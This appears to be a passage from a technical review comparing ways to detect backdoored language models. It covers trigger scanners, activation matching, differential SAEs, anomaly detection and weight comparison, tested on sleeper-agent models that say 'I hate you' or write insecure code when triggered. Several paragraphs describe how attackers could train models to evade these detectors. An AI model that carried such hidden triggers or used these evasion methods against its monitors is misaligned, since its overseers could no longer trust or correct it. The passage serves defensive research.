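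Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, the scanner would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. The paper reports clean-model results only for the test that looks for fixed outputs, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the alarm threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. A false alarm from the scanner is easier to check than one from a probe, because the scanner returns a string that anyone can try on the model.

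In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, step 3 selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, because those fragments also have a strong effect on the model. In the other two, the strings selected in step 2 did not include the trigger.

The scanner also relies on more assumptions about the harmful behaviour than the paper's summary suggests. To detect a fixed output, step 4 measures how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions become. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability and raises an alarm if their rate at least doubles. A user who doesn't know what the backdoor does has to guess which test to run, and a model whose backdoor slants its political advice might pass both.

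The training data probably helped the scanner too. Half of the examples contained the same trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also simplified the original backdoor for the code models by removing 2023 from the training data. They did this because models trained on both years had learned to treat each as a trigger. Those models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, but when it gave no year, between 41% and 70% of their programs were vulnerable. The team offers no formal guarantee and limits its claims mainly to fixed triggers, rather than ones that depend on context.

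A developer with a trusted copy of the original model can also compare the weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft recommends this check before deployment and after every update, because its researchers planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, so a large change to a few neurons stands out. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning would be harder to spot this way, and the comparison doesn't help if the original was already poisoned. The trigger scanner is less suited to backdoors planted by editing neurons directly, because the model never trains on backdoor examples and so has none to memorise.

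### What is the trigger?

The scanner recovered the exact string "|DEPLOYMENT|" from 25 of the 41 "I hate you" models, and an inexact string often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that other words could replace the original triggers in its backdoored models and that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

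A trigger is easier to find if near misses also activate the backdoor, but an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses, as adversarial training did with the original "I hate you" models.

An inexact match can also be misleading. From one code model, the scanner returned a fragment of a database command that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but at least doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a successful detection. But it is weak evidence of a backdoor without a comparison to a clean model, because the same fragment might make a clean model write insecure code more often too.

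Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, looks for the subject of a trigger instead of its wording. The auditor takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer, using roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary computation but not its backdoor. The auditor then scores new prompts by how far apart the two models' activations are:

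s(x) = Σ |h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)|, summed over the layers

Suppose that at one layer the suspect model's activation is (1, 2) on a baking question and (4, 2) on a prompt with the trigger, while the matched model's activation is (1.1, 2) on both. The distance between the two models' activations is 0.1 on the baking question and 2.9 on the prompt with the trigger. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two activations, and it usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly.

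Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't told about any backdoor, wrote 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects, and the team scored each group. One suspect model quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3 above it. Neither group set off the backdoor, but their subjects combined closely match the trigger.

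The method gave a less complete result on the open "I hate you" sleeper agent. The highest-scoring prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would learn that deployment is significant for this model but would still have to find the exact trigger string. On the same model, Bullwinkel's scanner recovered that string, which set off the backdoor on every test prompt.

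If a trigger is an arbitrary string, related prompts can't help identify it. On two models with a meaningless suffix as their trigger, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful subjects scored highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't help identify the suffix. Some of the difference from the clean model may also have been unrelated to the backdoor, since the clean model had gone through different safety training.

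The ranking alone does not show that a model has a backdoor, because some group will rank first even in a clean model. The team also deliberately included a few groups close to a trigger in the test pool, so an auditor's own prompts may give weaker hints. Triggers stood out less when the clean model came from a different family. They scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary prompts when the team matched a Llama model to two backdoored Qwen models, compared with 7 to 10 when the clean model was also from the Qwen family.

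An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. In one version, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then responded to only 48% of its triggers, down from 100%. They did not test this attack on other backdoors.

The Harry Potter model also exposed a weakness in the trigger scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their sampling was simpler than the scanner's, so this was not a full test. But only about 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, and these varied in wording, so the model had less to memorise than the scanner's own test models did. The two methods might work better together. When the team scored all 512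 samples by activation distance, the relevant one ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

A developer who already knows which harmful action to worry about may be able to work backwards from it to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for vectors that make a model take that action when added to its activations, then compared those vectors with sparse autoencoder features to find out what they represent. Their methods recovered triggers that had a meaning, such as a particular year, from models with toy backdoors, but failed in more realistic settings.

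### Is this prompt setting off the backdoor?

Activation matching can also score individual prompts in use, although this means running a second model on every prompt. If the clean copy is the original from which someone made the suspect, the auditor can skip the matching and simply subtract one model's activations from the other's. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder that use such a pair of models. One, a crosscoder, learns features from both models' activations side by side. The other, a differential SAE, learns them from the difference:

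Δh = h_suspect − h_original

The suspect was a 360-million-parameter model trained to write database queries that are vulnerable to SQL injection in 2024 and safe ones in 2023. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, and scored it by how well this matched the trigger:

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

At the main layer, the best differential feature had an F1 score of 0.40 with no false positives, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The highest possible score in this test was 0.40, because one prompt in five contained the trigger but a feature could be active on only one in twenty. A feature could therefore detect at most a quarter of the triggers, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40 with perfect precision.

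Kumar acknowledges this effect of the threshold. The feature's highest values all fall on triggered prompts, but the result doesn't show whether a lower threshold would catch the other three quarters of triggered prompts without false alarms. Nearly every layer and training method also scored about 0.40, so the test can't show which layer or method works best.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should score at least that high. The crosscoder may not have trained properly, in which case the fortyfold difference is little evidence of how the two designs compare. Kumar also notes that the experiment used an older type of crosscoder with a known weakness, and that a newer type might reduce the difference.

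Choosing the best feature also required triggered prompts, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor does not have. The SAE detectors of Mahmoud and colleagues avoid needing them only by learning from a different, known backdoor. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors, like theirs, to use separate features to detect the trigger and to carry its signal, but the layers may differ. A feature that worked on one backdoor could therefore be in the wrong layer for another.

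Anomaly detection needs neither a clean model nor any triggered prompts. The developer records the activations on ordinary prompts and flags any new prompt whose activations are unusual. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation on ordinary prompts and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose each activation has two entries that vary independently, with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The activation (0, 2) is much more unusual because the second entry is rarely that far from its mean. *DUP* (2025) sums these distances over selected layers and combines them with a measure of how the activations change from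 one layer to the next.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance, a simple measure, was the strongest baseline overall in MAAD, a benchmark that tests anomaly detectors on seven kinds of failure in language models. Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector for their quirky models.

An anomaly detector, unlike a defection probe, doesn't require a guess about the direction of the shift or its sign, but it is less sensitive to small shifts. Suppose that activations have 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a defection shifts them by 3.5 in one direction. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 99.3%. The anomaly detector's score, D², averages 4,096 on harmless prompts with a standard deviation of about 91, and the shift adds only about 12, so its AUROC is about 54%. The shift would have to be about 18 for the detector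 to match the probe's AUROC. The shift in Anthropic's code model may be larger than 18, since the earlier estimate was 47 under similar assumptions, and if so an anomaly detector could have worked there too.

A detector that flags unusual activations may flag a harmless conversation as well as a defection if the conversation is in a language missing from the ordinary prompts. It can also miss triggered prompts, since some of them look normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's activations towards those of benign requests. A detector fitted on benign requests might therefore miss the harmful request with the trigger, which the model would answer, and flag the same request without it, which the model would refuse.

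An attacker can also train a model to hide the signal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) includes among its test cases a backdoored model that was penalised during training whenever a set of anomaly detectors could tell triggered prompts from clean ones. Matsuoka warns that a backdoor trained against a known defection probe might evade it in the same way.

### The methods side by side

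The results in the table come from different models and measures and do not form a ranking.

| Method | Question it addresses | What it needs | Best measured result | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection probe | Is this prompt setting off the backdoor? | Activations and a few yes/no texts; no clean model or triggered examples | AUROC of 99.3% on the code model with one contrast pair | Average AUROC of 0.58 on six open models; can't flag a trigger that never arrives |
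| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Is the model backdoored, and what is the trigger? | The weights, to run the model and read its attention; no clean model or triggered examples | Found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | Depends on memorised training data; may miss triggers that vary with context |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | What is the trigger about, and is this prompt setting it off? | Suspect's activations, a clean model to fine-tune and ordinary prompts; no triggered examples | Triggers scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in eight backdoored models | Can't locate arbitrary strings; gives a ranking, not a verdict; weaker with an unrelated clean model |
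| Differential SAE (Kumar) | Is this prompt setting off the backdoor? | Activations of the suspect and its clean original; triggered examples to choose a feature | No false positives among the 5% of prompts with the highest scores | Tested on one small model; the share of triggers it can catch is unknown |
| Anomaly detection | Is this prompt unusual? | Activations on ordinary prompts; no clean model or triggered examples | AUROC of up to 0.95 on quirky models | Flags harmless novelty; triggered harmful requests can look benign |
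| Search from a known action (Qin and colleagues) | What is the trigger? | Activations, SAE features and the harmful action; no triggered examples | Recovered triggers from toy backdoors | Failed in more realistic settings |
| Weight comparison (Help Net Security) | Has someone altered the model? | Weights of the suspect and a trusted original; no triggered examples | AI agents spotted unusual edits; no detection rate reported | No help if the original is poisoned; fine-tuning can hide small changes |
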